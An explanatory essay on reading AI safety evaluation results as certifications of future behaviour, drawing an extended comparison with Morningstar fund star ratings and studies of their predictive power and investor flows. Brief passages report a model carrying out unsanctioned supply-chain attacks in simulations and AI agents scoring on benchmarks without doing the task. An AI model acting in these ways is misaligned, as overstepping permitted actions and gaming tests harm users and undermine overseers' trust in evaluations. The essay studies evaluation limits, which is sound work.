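# Reading past AI safety evaluations as certifications of future behavior

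## What a safety evaluation records and what a certification promises

A safety evaluation tests how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves or what harm it can do. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run others. Much of what outsiders know about a model's safety comes from the published results. These results record what happened in past tests, but many readers must make decisions about the future, and they often treat the results as if they certified how the system will behave.

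Suppose a developer puts 520 harmful requests to a language model and the model gives no harmful answers. The number comes from AdvBench, a public set of requests that Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts as one of the two most widely cited of its kind. A bank that wants an assistant for its customers reads the result, concludes that the model will not harm them in the coming year, and buys it. An insurer concludes that there will be few claims against the bank and prices a twelve-month policy accordingly. A regulator concludes that the model may stay on the market. These conclusions have some basis, since a model that refuses 520 harmful requests is probably safer than one that refuses 400 of them. But the developer saw only 520 answers, and all three conclusions are about millions of answers that the model has yet to give.

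### The tests and the documents

The 520 requests form a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University likens a benchmark to a class exam in which every student gets the same questions. Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them.

In a red-team test, people or programs search for inputs that make a system misbehave, and they can use each answer to decide what to try next. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways of doing this. Experts either take the model through the steps of a given scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. This takes far more labor than a benchmark, so the experts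 cover fewer areas and usually try each scenario only once. According to CSET, the outcome can also depend on the testers' expertise, their teamwork and even their mood on the day.

Both kinds of test measure stand-ins for harm. To assess whether a chatbot could help a terrorist release a pathogen, for example, testers check whether it gives relevant information or shortens the planning in a staged exercise. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about real attacks.

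Developers report many of their results in a system card, a document published with a model that describes it and the tests they ran on it. In the card for Claude 2, one of those Kaur examines, Anthropic reported that four of the 328 prompts held out for testing drew a response that was scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. This entry is typical in that it counts past results for one model on one set of prompts.

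A certification is a statement that a system meets a standard, and its issuer accepts that others will rely on it when they decide whether to use, insure or permit the system. A test result can support a certification only to the extent that the test has predictive validity, meaning that the score forecasts the later outcome its reader cares about. An insurer cares about claims, a bank about complaints and lost customers, and a regulator perhaps about a rare disaster that neither the insurer nor the bank would survive. A score might forecast complaints well without forecasting disasters at all, so it makes little sense to call a test "valid" without naming the outcome. Establishing predictive validity requires scores for a number of systems and a record of what those systems later did; inspecting the test items is not enough, however sensible they look.

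### The inference from test to use

The bank, the insurer and the regulator each take a developer's test of system S under conditions Q and infer from it how system S′ will behave later under conditions P. "Conditions" means everything about the requests and their setting, including who sends them, what they ask for, what language they are in, and what tools the system has. The second system is labeled S′ because the bank will rarely use exactly what the developer tested. The bank will add its own instructions and documents, and the developer may well replace the model before the insurance policy expires.

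Some simple bookkeeping shows what the inference has to cross. Write h(S, Q) for the harm rate of system S under conditions Q, that is, the share of its answers that are harmful, and let P₀ stand for the conditions of real use on the day of the test. Then

h(S′, P) = observed rate
+ [h(S, Q) − observed rate]
+ [h(S, P₀) − h(S, Q)]
+ [h(S′, P₀) − h(S, P₀)]
+ [h(S′, P) − h(S′, P₀)]

This is true by arithmetic, since everything on the right cancels except the term on the left. For the 520 prompts, the observed rate is zero, so the harm rate the three readers want consists entirely of the four brackets, and the test measured none of them.

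The first gap is sample size. A model with a low but real harm rate can get through 520 prompts by luck, and Kaur calculates that a clean result of this length is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.57%. The second gap is in conditions. The bank's customers mostly ask about overdrafts, and the few who mean harm may not word their requests the way a public test set does. The third gap is between systems, which can differ widely even when they come from the same developer. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software on which other software depends) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A reader who had applied the older models' results to the new one would have been too optimistic. The fourth gap is time. Users find new uses and attackers find new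 tricks, so next year's conditions differ from today's even if nobody changes the system.

Kaur sets out three requirements for inferring how a model will behave in deployment from how it behaved in testing. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in use, and good behavior on the test items must reflect a general property of the model rather than familiarity with similar items. These requirements concern a single system, so a buyer or insurer looking a year ahead must also account for changes to the system and the passage of time.

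Kaur also points out that without some assumption linking P to Q, a clean result under Q puts no upper limit on the harm rate under P. Imagine a model that does harm only in reply to one kind of request. If that kind makes up almost none of the test and almost all of the use, the model will probably pass the test and then do harm nearly every time it is used. Nobody expects a case so extreme, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how test and use resemble each other. Readers who take the result as a forecast have made that assumption, whether or not they have examined it.

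### Ranking and level

AI researchers can rely on benchmarks every day, despite the weakness of this inference, because they mostly use them for something less demanding. *Compass and certificate*, a 2026 essay by Stanford's Koyejo, separates two uses of the same score. A team building a model uses a benchmark as a compass, to learn whether the new version is better than the old one. The scores can all be too high as long as they rank the versions correctly. Someone outside the team who must decide whether to trust the model needs a certificate, which requires the level of the score to be correct so that it shows how often the system fails.

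In 1967 Michael Scriven, writing about school curricula, drew a similar distinction between formative evaluation, which helps improve a thing during development, and summative evaluation, which judges at the end whether it works. Koyejo matches the compass to formative evaluation and the certificate to the most demanding form of summative evaluation. The match is loose. A developer that blocks any release scoring below a fixed mark is using an absolute score internally, and a buyer who picks the top system on a public leaderboard is using a ranking to make a final judgment. According to Koyejo, the trouble starts when people take a number produced for one of these purposes and use it for another without the evidence that the new purpose needs.

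The two uses also put different people at risk. A team that misreads an evaluation it uses to guide development wastes some weeks of training, and the loss is its own. When a system wrongly clears a bar for release, the harm usually falls on users who had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before it commits. A regulator has less room to experiment, Koyejo argues, and faces developers who will optimize for whatever bar the rule contains, so it needs the best evidence.

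An experiment on image recognition shows how far systems' scores can change without a matching change in their ranking. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared their image classifiers on the same portion of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Many suspected that the classifiers had become fitted to those particular pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same online platform to check the labels. Then they ran the existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new pictures.

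Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The classifier that had been best on the old pictures dropped from 83% to 72%. Yet the order hardly moved: that classifier slipped from first place to third, the one in fourth place rose to first, and AlexNet, a famous early network, stayed in 64th. A straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, a classifier that had scored 80% would score 68.6% on the new pictures, and one that had scored 70% would score 57.5%. The better classifier's lead would grow from 10 points to 11.1.

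Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Chance could not account for it, because with 10,000 pictures the sampling error is at most about one point. The newest classifiers lost less than the older ones, which counts against overfitting to the old pictures. Overfitting should have made the newest classifiers lose the most, because their designers had had the most opportunity to tune them to the old test. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of pictures. The new ones were slightly harder, and when the team kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the classifiers recovered their old scores almost exactly.

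The old scores would have been a good guide to choosing a classifier, but an insurer using them to estimate its mistakes would have expected about 17 errors in every hundred pictures and paid for 28. This was an easy test of whether past scores predict later performance. The systems were the same, the sample was large, and the researchers had done their best to keep the conditions and the period of the pictures constant. Of the four gaps, only the gap in conditions had opened, and that was enough to make the expected error rate far too low.

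The result is now old, and it concerned accuracy, which may not behave like a harm rate. It also doesn't guarantee that rankings hold. Koyejo calls it "a proof of possibility" and lists reasons rankings have since become less reliable. Some developers train their models toward the test task more than others do, which distorts comparisons. Close to half of the widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, and AI agents can sometimes score points without doing the task. A buyer who only wants to know which of two models is safer has an easier question than the insurer, but still needs some evidence that the test ranking holds in use.

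### The UK institute on certification

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, evaluated 16 models in its first year. In *Early lessons*, published on 24 October 2024, its staff wrote that they considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, by which they meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. They described an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. They wanted evaluations to be "predictive", but in a narrower sense than predictive validity. They meant that a good test should show how close a model has come to a dangerous capability before the model reaches it.

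Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* stated more bluntly that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. The October objection would lapse if this young science matured, but better tests would not remove the November one, because it concerns what the institute is for.

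The institute has changed its name since then (it was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), but there is no sign that it has changed its position. At the end of November 2026, its directors sent the Prime Minister de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The warning is about methods for making systems safe, and only indirectly about tests, but it would be strange coming from an institute that was preparing to certify systems. Parliament has not given it that job either. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails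 for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, notes that the institute "is not a regulator" and lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Buyers who treat the institute's tests as an official seal of approval are therefore relying on a promise it has expressly refused to make.

### Why compare mutual funds

People treated records of past performance as forecasts long before language models existed, and researchers can measure this best in mutual funds, which pool many investors' money to buy shares or bonds. The research company Morningstar gives funds one to five stars for their past return, adjusted for risk and compared with similar funds. An investor who moves savings into a fund because it has five stars is betting that it will do well. Researchers can track these bets through fund flows, the money that investors add or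 withdraw, and compare them with the returns that funds publish. Decades of this data show that the stars predict returns weakly but that investors respond to them strongly. Comparable data for AI evaluations is scarce, because few buyers or insurers disclose how much weight they gave to a test result, and much of the harm that systems do in use is never publicly counted. The comparison is also limited because a star rating only ranks funds against each other, whereas people may read a clean safety test as a measure of how safe a system is in absolute terms. In addition, a poor return appears in every investor's account, while a rare AI failure may go unseen for years. The fund evidence therefore cannot establish how well a given AI test predicts, but it can show how people behave when they have a simple grade for the past and want to know the future, and how far outcomes can differ from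 the grade without deterring them.

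## How well fund star ratings predict returns

Morningstar introduced its star rating in 1985 as a grade for past performance. Morningstar researchers Ptak, Davidson and colleagues (2016) recall in *The Morningstar Rating for Funds* that fund companies then advertised mainly short-term returns and that investors heard little about risk or sales charges. By 2016, the company was rating more than 217,000 investments in 72 countries and had enough years of data to check how funds did after they received their stars.

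### How a fund gets its stars

Morningstar (2023) sets out the calculation in a guide to its method. The company starts with a fund's monthly returns after running costs. (Until October 2016 it also subtracted sales charges, the one-off fees that some investors pay to buy or sell.) From each month's return it removes what the investor could have earned without risk, for example on short-term government debt:

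ERₜ = (1 + fund's return in month t) / (1 + risk-free return in month t) − 1

It then combines the months into a single yearly figure:

risk-adjusted return = [ (1/T) × Σ (1 + ERₜ)⁻² ]⁻⁶ − 1

T is the number of months, and Σ is the sum over them. The power of −2 makes bad months count for more than good ones. Raising one month's return from −20% to zero improves a fund's score nearly twice as much as raising one from zero to +20%. The power of −6 converts the average into an annual return. The result is the steady return that Morningstar assumes a typical cautious investor would accept in exchange for the fund's uneven returns.

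Suppose two funds beat the risk-free rate by an average of 2% a month. One beats it by exactly 2% every month, while the other trails it by 4%, beats it by 2% and beats it by 8% equally often. Under the formula, the uneven fund's returns are equivalent to a steady 1.65% a month, so its risk-adjusted return is 21.7% a year, compared with 26.8% for the steady fund.

Morningstar next ranks each fund against others in its category, such as funds that hold shares in large US companies. The top 10% get five stars, the next 22.5% four, the middle 35% three, the next 22.5% two and the bottom 10% one. Morningstar does this separately for the last three, five and ten years, then takes a weighted average of the stars. For a fund with at least ten years of history, the weights are 50% for the ten-year rating, 30% for the five-year and 20% for the three-year. For a fund between five and ten years old,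 they are 60% for the five-year rating and 40% for the three-year. A fund between three and five years old has only a three-year rating, and a younger fund has none.

A fund at least ten years old with three stars for its ten-year record and two stars for its three- and five-year records has a weighted average of 2.5, which Morningstar rounds up to three. The last three years count for more than their own 20% weight because they are also part of the five- and ten-year records. If every month within a record counts equally, they make up about 53% of such a fund's overall rating.

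The stars rank funds against others in their category, so a fund that lost a fifth of its investors' money still gets five stars if nine-tenths of its category did worse. A fund can also gain stars because Morningstar changes the group it belongs to. In November 1996 the company moved international stock funds into their own class, and *The Morningstar Mutual Fund Star Ratings* (Morey, 2000) describes one that had three stars that October and five in January. In 2002 Morningstar replaced those broad classes with today's narrower categories and introduced its current risk formula.

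### Tests against later returns

Matthew Morey, a professor at Pace University, and Christopher Blake tested the older version of Morningstar's star ratings on 635 diversified US stock funds that were rated in January 1993 and open to new investors. They followed the funds for one, three and five years and measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's average return above the risk-free rate divided by how much its returns vary.

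Blake and Morey found that funds with one or two stars later performed significantly worse than the rest. They found no statistically significant difference among funds with three, four and five stars. The pattern held for other periods and other styles of fund, although the top-rated funds of 1993 outperformed the middle-rated ones on a single, more elaborate measure. Of the 635 funds in this sample, 89 had two stars and only seven had one, so the evidence on one-star funds is thin.

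Fund companies tend to close or merge their failures, so a researcher who looks only at surviving funds will overestimate how well low-rated funds did. When a fund disappeared, Blake and Morey filled in its remaining months with the average return of funds of the same style. This is sensible, but it treats investors in a failed fund as if they had moved to an average one, which probably makes the low-rated group look a little better than it was.

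They also built a rival rating, ranking the same funds by their Sharpe ratios for 1990 to 1992 and giving each number of stars to as many funds as Morningstar did. By Morey's account, the rival probably predicted worse than Morningstar's stars, since its three-star funds beat its four- and five-star funds over all three horizons. This suggests that past returns contain little information about which good funds will stay good, and that Morningstar's formula was not the main weakness.

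Ptak and colleagues used two methods to test the newer star ratings on funds around the world from January 2003 to December 2015. Their data grew from about 7,700 funds to about 44,000 and included funds that had since closed.

Monthly regressions compared each fund's stars with its return in a later month, after adjusting for fees and for the kinds of risk the fund took. On average across these regressions, five-star stock funds beat one-star stock funds by 1.03 percentage points a year. The advantage was 1.09 points for bond funds and 1.75 for funds that mix stocks and bonds.

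The figure for stock funds is uncertain. It adds together two differences: five-star funds beat three-star funds by 0.55 points, and one-star funds trailed them by 0.48. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. After the adjustments, one-star stock funds did better than three-star ones in almost exactly half of the months. The results for bond and mixed funds were much more certain. For "alternative" funds, which use less conventional strategies, the researchers found no convincing relation between ratings and returns.

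Their other method, an event study, comes closer to what an investor would experience. They sorted funds by stars each month and averaged the returns that followed, without adjusting for fees or risk. A closed fund counted until the month it disappeared. For stock funds the average total returns were:

| Stars | Return over three years | Return over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.78% | 33.86% |
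| 2 | 25.74% | 33.36% |
| 3 | 26.18% | 33.92% |
| 4 | 27.28% | 35.43% |
| 5 | 27.74% | 35.17% |

An investor who put $10,000 into an average five-star fund would have had $12,774 after three years, $196 more than in an average one-star fund. Ptak and colleagues report this gap as 0.64 percentage points a year, though the returns in the table imply about 0.56. Over five years the gap was about 0.2 points a year, and four-star funds did slightly better than five-star funds. The researchers concluded that the stars had "moderate predictive ability" for risk-adjusted returns and less for simple returns.

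These are averages over large groups, but most people buy only a handful of funds. *Morningstar Ratings Fail over a Full Market Cycle* (Advisor Perspectives, 2009) reports a test closer to their situation, which compared randomly chosen pairs of funds whose ratings differed by one star. Across five types of fund, the higher-rated fund earned more 50.6% of the time. Among funds holding US municipal bonds, a five-star fund beat a four-star fund only 34.2% of the time. The test used raw returns, which the stars don't directly measure, but adjusting for risk improved the results only very slightly. Nearly all the image classifiers that Recht and colleagues retested kept their places on the new pictures, whereas funds keep their order only when averaged over large groups.

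### The Journal's count

In The Wall Street Journal, Grind, McGinty and Krouse (2017) examined about three million monthly star ratings since 2003, covering more than 10,800 funds. They checked what rating each fund earned for the years after it received its stars.

Of the funds with five stars overall, 12% performed well enough over the next five years to earn five stars for that period, and 10% did badly enough to earn one star. By design, about 10% of all funds get five stars for any given period and about 10% get one. A five-star fund was therefore slightly more likely than a randomly chosen fund to earn five stars for the next five years, and about as likely to earn one.

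Among funds holding US shares, the largest group, picking five-star funds gave worse results than picking at random. Only 7% of five-star funds earned five stars for the next five years, and 6% for the next ten. They were more likely to earn one star than five over every period the reporters checked. Taxable bond funds did better, with 16% repeating their five stars over five years and 8% falling to one. Half of the funds that gained a fifth star for the first time had lost it after three months.

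The reporters also calculated averages for each starting grade. Ten years on, according to Financial Advisor, funds that had started with five stars averaged 3.0 for the decade, three-star funds averaged 2.5 and one-star funds 1.9. The original distance between the top and bottom grades was four stars. The later distance was

3.0 − 1.9 = 1.1 stars, and 1.1 / 4 = 0.275

so about 28% of the gap survived. The three-star funds fall close to a straight line between the two extremes, which means the same fraction works as a rule of thumb anywhere on the scale: for each extra star a fund has today, expect it to do a little over a quarter of a star better in the next ten years. Someone who reads the stars as a forecast and expects the full difference to last is overestimating it by a factor of more than three.

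But the averages leave out the funds that closed. According to Coyote Blog's *Confirmation Bias and the Morningstar Story in the WSJ* (2017), which read its figures from the Journal's chart, 59% of one-star funds and 22% of five-star funds closed or merged within ten years. Leaving them out makes the one-star group in particular look better than it was.

If every closed fund had earned one star, the five-star group's average would fall from 3.0 to about 2.6, and the one-star group's from 1.9 to about 1.4. The gap between them would be about 1.2 stars, or 30% of the original four, so the estimate of how much of the gap persists barely changes. This assumption is crude, since companies sometimes merge decent funds for business reasons. Closures also matter in themselves because they can force investors to find a replacement and sometimes to pay tax, and the star ratings predicted them fairly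 well.

Another weakness in the method, raised in Advisor Perspectives' *Morningstar versus The Wall Street Journal* (2017), is that the reporters compared funds' stars with their later stars, not their later returns. The gap of 1.1 stars can't be converted into a difference in returns, because the returns separating one grade from the next vary by category and period. The event study's figure of roughly half a percentage point a year over three years is the better guide to returns.

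### Morningstar's reply

Morningstar's executives answered that the Journal had proved their case, because five-star funds had gone on to do better than four-star funds, four-star better than three-star, and so on down. In *The Wall Street Journal's statistical fog* (2017), Don Phillips, a managing director, challenged readers to sort 10,000 of anything into five groups and correctly predict the order in which the groups would finish ten years later. Morningstar's chief executive, Kunal Kapoor, called the result "tilting the odds in investors' favor."

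The star ratings correctly predicted the order of the five groups' returns. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because five groups can finish in 120 different orders. But a correct order is weak evidence that the returns differed by a useful amount. When each group contains hundreds or thousands of funds, luck largely averages out, and even a tiny advantage per star is enough to produce the predicted order.

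Phillips also argued that five-star funds should be compared with a random fund. Of the five-star funds, 14% earned five stars for the next ten years, while a random fund has a 10% chance, so the stars improved an investor's odds by 40%. This is also correct, although 86% of the five-star funds did not repeat. Jeffrey Ptak, the lead researcher of the 2016 study, defined success more broadly, as a later rating of four or five stars, and counted funds that merged or closed as failures. ThinkAdvisor's *How Advisors Really Use Morningstar Fund Ratings* (2017) reports that, on that definition, five-star funds succeeded about seven times as often as one-star funds. The ratio is high largely because one-star funds did so badly, so it is a good reason to avoid them but a much weaker reason to prefer five stars to three.

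Phillips was wrong to suggest that the later averages were all three stars or lower because funds launched after the original ratings had taken the top places. A fund needs ten years of returns to get a ten-year rating, so those funds could not have been in the ranking. The only newcomers would have been funds that already existed but were still too young for stars. The reporters may also have lowered the averages by counting every share class of a fund (versions of the same portfolio with different fees), whereas Morningstar counts each portfolio once when it sets the grades. Whatever the cause, three-star funds averaged only 2.5 stars afterwards, so funds that later averaged 3.0 still did half a star better.

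The company also defended itself by telling Grind and colleagues that it had "always been very clear" that the stars were not a forecast. In the same written statement it called the stars "moderately predictive," and a month earlier it had published a study describing highly rated funds as more likely to outperform in the future. These positions are compatible, since a grade for past performance can also predict future performance a little. But the disclaimer is of limited help to investors deciding how much to rely on the stars, because how strongly the stars predict returns matters more to that decision than what the company intended.

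Morningstar's *Rating Our Ratings* (Ptak, 2022) followed US funds up to February 2022 and again found that those with more stars were more likely to survive and to beat their peers' average. Funds with five stars at the start of a ten-year period were almost four times as likely as one-star funds to have four or five at the end. Nearly 80% of the one-star funds finished with one or two stars or closed (Morningstar, 2022). But even the highest-rated groups did not, on average, beat the market indexes for their categories, which an investor could have matched closely with a cheap index fund.

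### Fees as a rival predictor

Before crediting a predictor, one should ask how well a simpler one would have done. For funds, the obvious simpler predictor is the expense ratio, the share of an investor's money that the fund takes each year in fees. Morningstar's *How Expense Ratios & Star Ratings Predict Success* describes how the company compared the two in 2010. It measured the results of funds from 2005 to 2008 up to March 2010, then compared the gap between the cheapest and most expensive fifths of funds with the gap between five-star and one-star funds. One measure was the share of funds that both survived and outperformed, so closed funds counted as failures.

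Low-cost funds beat high-cost ones in every period and on every measure tested. Russell Kinnell, who wrote up the results, called expense ratios "the most dependable predictor of performance." My Money Blog quotes this passage in *Morningstar Star Ratings vs Expense Ratios* and complains that Morningstar's executives left it out of their reply to the Journal.

Fees predict returns well because a fund that charges 1.5% a year must earn one percentage point more before fees, every year, to match one that charges 0.5%. Fees are also known in advance from the fund's documents, while good stock-picking may or may not happen again. Because Morningstar measures returns after costs, fees also help determine the stars, and Ptak and colleagues think this is probably why the gap between high- and low-rated funds lasts over longer periods. If so, some of the apparent predictive power of past performance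 comes from fees.

More recent work has reached similar conclusions. Morningstar (2026) compared European funds using data to the end of 2025 and found that cheaper actively managed funds had better odds of long-run success. Morningstar's *Past Performance Is Still Not a Promise*, which draws on nearly 11,500 European funds, suggests that other signals may be more informative to investors than a fund's track record.

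### Why the best funds fall back

The main reason is regression to the mean. A fund's record reflects some lasting qualities, such as the manager's skill and the fees, and a lot of luck. Funds at the very top of a ranking usually had both in their favor. In the next period the lasting qualities are still there, but there's no reason to expect the luck to repeat, so the group's average falls toward the middle. The average of the worst funds rises for the same reason, and both changes can happen without any manager getting better or worse.

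In the simplest version of this idea,

expected later score = average + r × (past score − average)

where r is the share of the variation in past scores that comes from lasting differences. If funds differed only by luck, r would be zero and five-star funds would be no better than others afterwards. If luck played no part, r would be one and they would keep their five stars. The Journal's averages give an r of about 0.28. Stars are coarse ranks and many funds closed, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that luck and changing circumstances account for most of the difference between a five-star and a one-star record.

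Phillips also wrote that five-star funds "can't go to six; they can only decline." The ceiling is real, but it doesn't force their average rating down to three. If the stars measured something stable with little error, most five-star funds would keep all five. The further the group's average falls, the less useful the original rating was as a forecast.

Short records make the problem worse because luck has had less time to average out, and extreme ratings tend to come from short records. Morey points out that young funds are more likely to receive one or five stars, since Morningstar rates them on three years alone, while an old fund's rating averages three grades.

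The economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green offered a different explanation in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). In their model, some managers are skilled, and investors learn which ones from past returns and send them more money. But good investment ideas are limited, and beating the market is harder with a larger fund. Money keeps coming in until investors can expect no more from the skilled manager, after fees, than from an index fund.

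If a manager's ideas can earn $10 million a year more than the index, whatever the size of the fund, then a $200 million fund beats the index by five percentage points, or four after a 1% fee. That record earns the fund its fifth star, which brings in new money. Once the fund reaches $1 billion, the same $10 million is only 1%, which the fee cancels out, so investors earn the same as the index. The manager is as skilled as before and now collects $10 million a year in fees, up from $2 million.

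If Berk and Green are right, a fund's high rating may reflect its manager's skill and still predict returns poorly, because investors use up the advantage by putting more money into the fund. The Buffalo Emerging Opportunities Fund, a case in Grind and colleagues' article, fits this account. It quadrupled in size within five months of getting its fifth star in 2013 and trailed about 95% of its peers the next year. But a fund that had only been lucky could have done the same, so one case can't show which explanation is right.

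The model explains the bottom of the ranking less well. It predicts that investors will leave poor funds until those that remain do no worse than an index fund, but low-rated funds keep lagging, probably because fees are high and customers are slow to leave. The mechanism also has no close parallel in AI. A language model's answers don't get worse because more banks buy it, although wide use does give attackers more reason to study it. Regression to the mean applies more directly, since a buyer who picks the highest-scoring of many language models is partly picking the one that was luckiest on the test.

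## How strongly investors follow fund ratings despite warnings

The stars predict returns only weakly, but investors' money follows them closely. Economists can measure this without seeing anyone's account, because a fund's size and return together show how much money came in:

flow in a month = (assets at the end / assets at the start) − (1 + return)

A fund that starts the month with $100 million, earns 5% and ends with $108 million has taken in $3 million from investors, a flow of 3%.

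### Where the money goes

An investor looking for a skilled manager should discount returns that came only from taking risk, because a fund full of risky shares will do well whenever the market rises, whoever runs it. Economists use asset-pricing models to estimate how much of a fund's return came from risk, and they call the rest its alpha. The simplest of these models, the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), adjusts only for how strongly a fund moves with the market. Two prominent studies from 2016 concluded that investors behave roughly as if they made this adjustment.

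Itzhak Ben-David, Jiacui Li, Andrea Rossi and Yang Song doubted that investors use asset-pricing models to choose funds, since most fund investors are ordinary households. *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, their summary of their research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that five-star funds made up 7.4% of the sample (counting each fund once for every month) and attracted $656 billion. The funds that ranked best on the common asset-pricing models attracted $274 billion to $326 billion.

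They also counted how often each signal agreed with fund flows, meaning that it was favorable and investors added money, or unfavorable and they withdrew it. The stars agreed up to 67.9% of the time, the CAPM 60.6%, and the other models between 57.0% and 59.9%. Random guessing would agree about half the time, so the stars beat it by up to about 18 percentage points and the CAPM, the best model, by about 11.

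The four economists also tested whether investors care about risk but leave the adjustment for it to Morningstar, whose formula penalizes uneven returns. Investors avoided volatile funds only to the extent that volatility had lowered their star ratings. The volatility reflected in ratings accounts for 3.6% of the differences in volatility between funds, and investors ignored the other 96.4%. The economists also showed that simulated investors who made no adjustment for risk would have produced the pattern that one of the 2016 studies had taken as evidence of such an adjustment.

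Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2022) found that simple performance chasing best explains flows into both index funds and actively managed funds. An index fund copies a list of shares, so its manager has almost no opportunity to show skill in picking them, and investors who chase its past returns can hardly be looking for that skill.

### When a fund gains a star

None of this proves that the star ratings caused the flows. Five-star funds also have high recent returns and, on average, lower fees, and their companies may promote them more heavily. Many buyers may have chosen these funds for those reasons without looking at the rating.

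Diane Del Guercio and Paula Tkac (2001) studied what happens when a fund's stars first appear or change. When a fund turns three and gets its first rating, its record is nearly the same as the month before, but investors can now see a grade. They followed 3,388 US stock funds from November 1996 to October 1999 and estimated how much money each would normally have attracted. With a first rating of five stars, the average fund attracted $26 million more than expected over six months, a 53% increase. This implies an expected flow of about $49 million and an actual flow of about $75 million.

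In *Star Power*, Del Guercio and Tkac (2008) extended the method to more than 10,000 rating changes. Investors added money after upgrades and withdrew it after downgrades, some of it in the same month. Del Guercio and Tkac concluded that investors were responding to the change in stars, not to changes in the underlying performance figures. The withdrawals are notable because studies that only compare good and bad funds had found little sign that investors withdraw money from funds that perform poorly.

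This method depends on a good estimate of what would have happened without the new star. Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz reduced that dependence by comparing funds just above and just below a rating cutoff. A fund at the 90th percentile of its category gets five stars and a fund at the 89th gets four, although their records are almost identical. If managers' skill doesn't jump at the cutoff, any jump in flows there must come from the star.

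Reuter and Zitzewitz (2015), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, used data on nearly every US mutual fund from December 1996 to August 2009. They compared funds within five percentile places of a threshold by fitting an equation of this form:

next month's flow = δ × above + λ × percentile rank + other known factors + error

"Above" is 1 for funds over the threshold and 0 for funds under it. The rank term accounts for the gradual effect of a slightly better record, so δ measures only the jump at the threshold. Across all four thresholds, funds just above the line received about 0.43 percentage points more money in the next month than funds just below it. The jump was largest between four and five stars. There was almost no difference in flows in the month before investors could react, so the funds above the line had not been more popular all along.

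The published version, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021), estimates that having five stars instead of four brings in extra money equal to about 6% of a fund's assets over 24 months. A $1 billion fund that charges 1% would have an extra $60 million to manage and, once all of it has arrived, an extra $600,000 a year in fees.

### How much of the gap the stars explain

The raw difference between the top and bottom grades is far larger. In the 2015 paper, the typical five-star fund grew by 23 percentage points over two years compared with others in its category, while the typical one-star fund shrank by 18. The gap was 41 points, and Reuter and Zitzewitz calculated that the stars themselves caused about 9 of them:

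9 / 41 = 0.22

This is the source of the estimate that the stars cause only about 22% of the difference in flows. *Do Mutual Fund Managers Care About Star Ratings?* (Kim, 2019) repeats that estimate. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is rough because it applies what happens close to the thresholds to funds that are nowhere near one. It may also be somewhat low, since the later estimate of 6% for the step from four to five stars would leave only about 3 points for the other three steps combined.

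Even so, it changes how to read the larger numbers. The $656 billion is the money that went to five-star funds, and most of it would probably have gone to much the same funds if Morningstar had never awarded a star. Multiplying it by 22% would not give the stars' contribution, because the 22% describes a gap between two groups, not the total for one of them. Likewise, the 67.9% agreement between stars and flows shows that the stars are a good guide to where investors put their money, but this could be true even if the stars influenced no one.

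The estimate is compatible with Del Guercio and Tkac's finding that star ratings matter more to investors than the underlying figures. They studied short periods in which a fund's rating changed but its record barely did. One-star and five-star funds have very different records, so investors can respond to much more than the rating.

Only some of the other 78% is sensible investing, such as money that goes to well-rated funds because they have low fees. Someone who never sees a star but buys a fund because it earned 20% last year is making the same forecast, from the same kind of evidence, as someone who follows the ratings. The 22% measures only the effect of turning a record into a simple grade. Treating the record as a forecast must account for a larger share, though these studies don't show how much larger.

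Rau and two coauthors found evidence of how mechanical this habit can be when they studied returns over standard periods, such as the past year. These figures change both when a new month enters the period and when an old one drops out. Suppose a fund loses 10% in January and then earns 1% in every following month. At the end of December, its one-year return is 0.4%. A month later, January's loss has dropped out and the one-year return is 12.7%, although the fund has only earned another 1%. Investors reacted as strongly to old returns leaving the period as to new ones entering it, even though the old returns had been available for a year.

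The comparison at the thresholds also tests Berk and Green's theory that skilled managers' results fade because investors give them too much money. Investors sent extra money to funds just above a threshold, whose managers were no better than those just below it, so if size harms returns, these funds should have done worse afterwards. Reuter and Zitzewitz detected no such harm. In the 2015 version, a fund that beat its peers by one percentage point in a year kept about 0.09 points of that lead the next year, and correcting for the effect of size barely changed the figure. Luck is therefore the better explanation for why most winning records fade. However, the test covers funds that grew by a few percent more than they otherwise would have, so it is weaker evidence about a fund that quadruples in size.

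### The change of method in 2002

In June 2002, Morningstar changed how it ranked US stock funds, which gave economists a natural experiment, an event that changes one influence while leaving most others alone. Before then, it ranked all these funds against each other. Funds with the same style, such as those that hold small, fast-growing companies, tend to rise and fall together, so when a style did well, most of its funds gained stars. In the months before the change, the average ratings of the best and worst styles differed by up to two stars. From the end of June, Morningstar divided diversified funds into nine styles and ranked each fund only against others of its style, and these differences shrank sharply.

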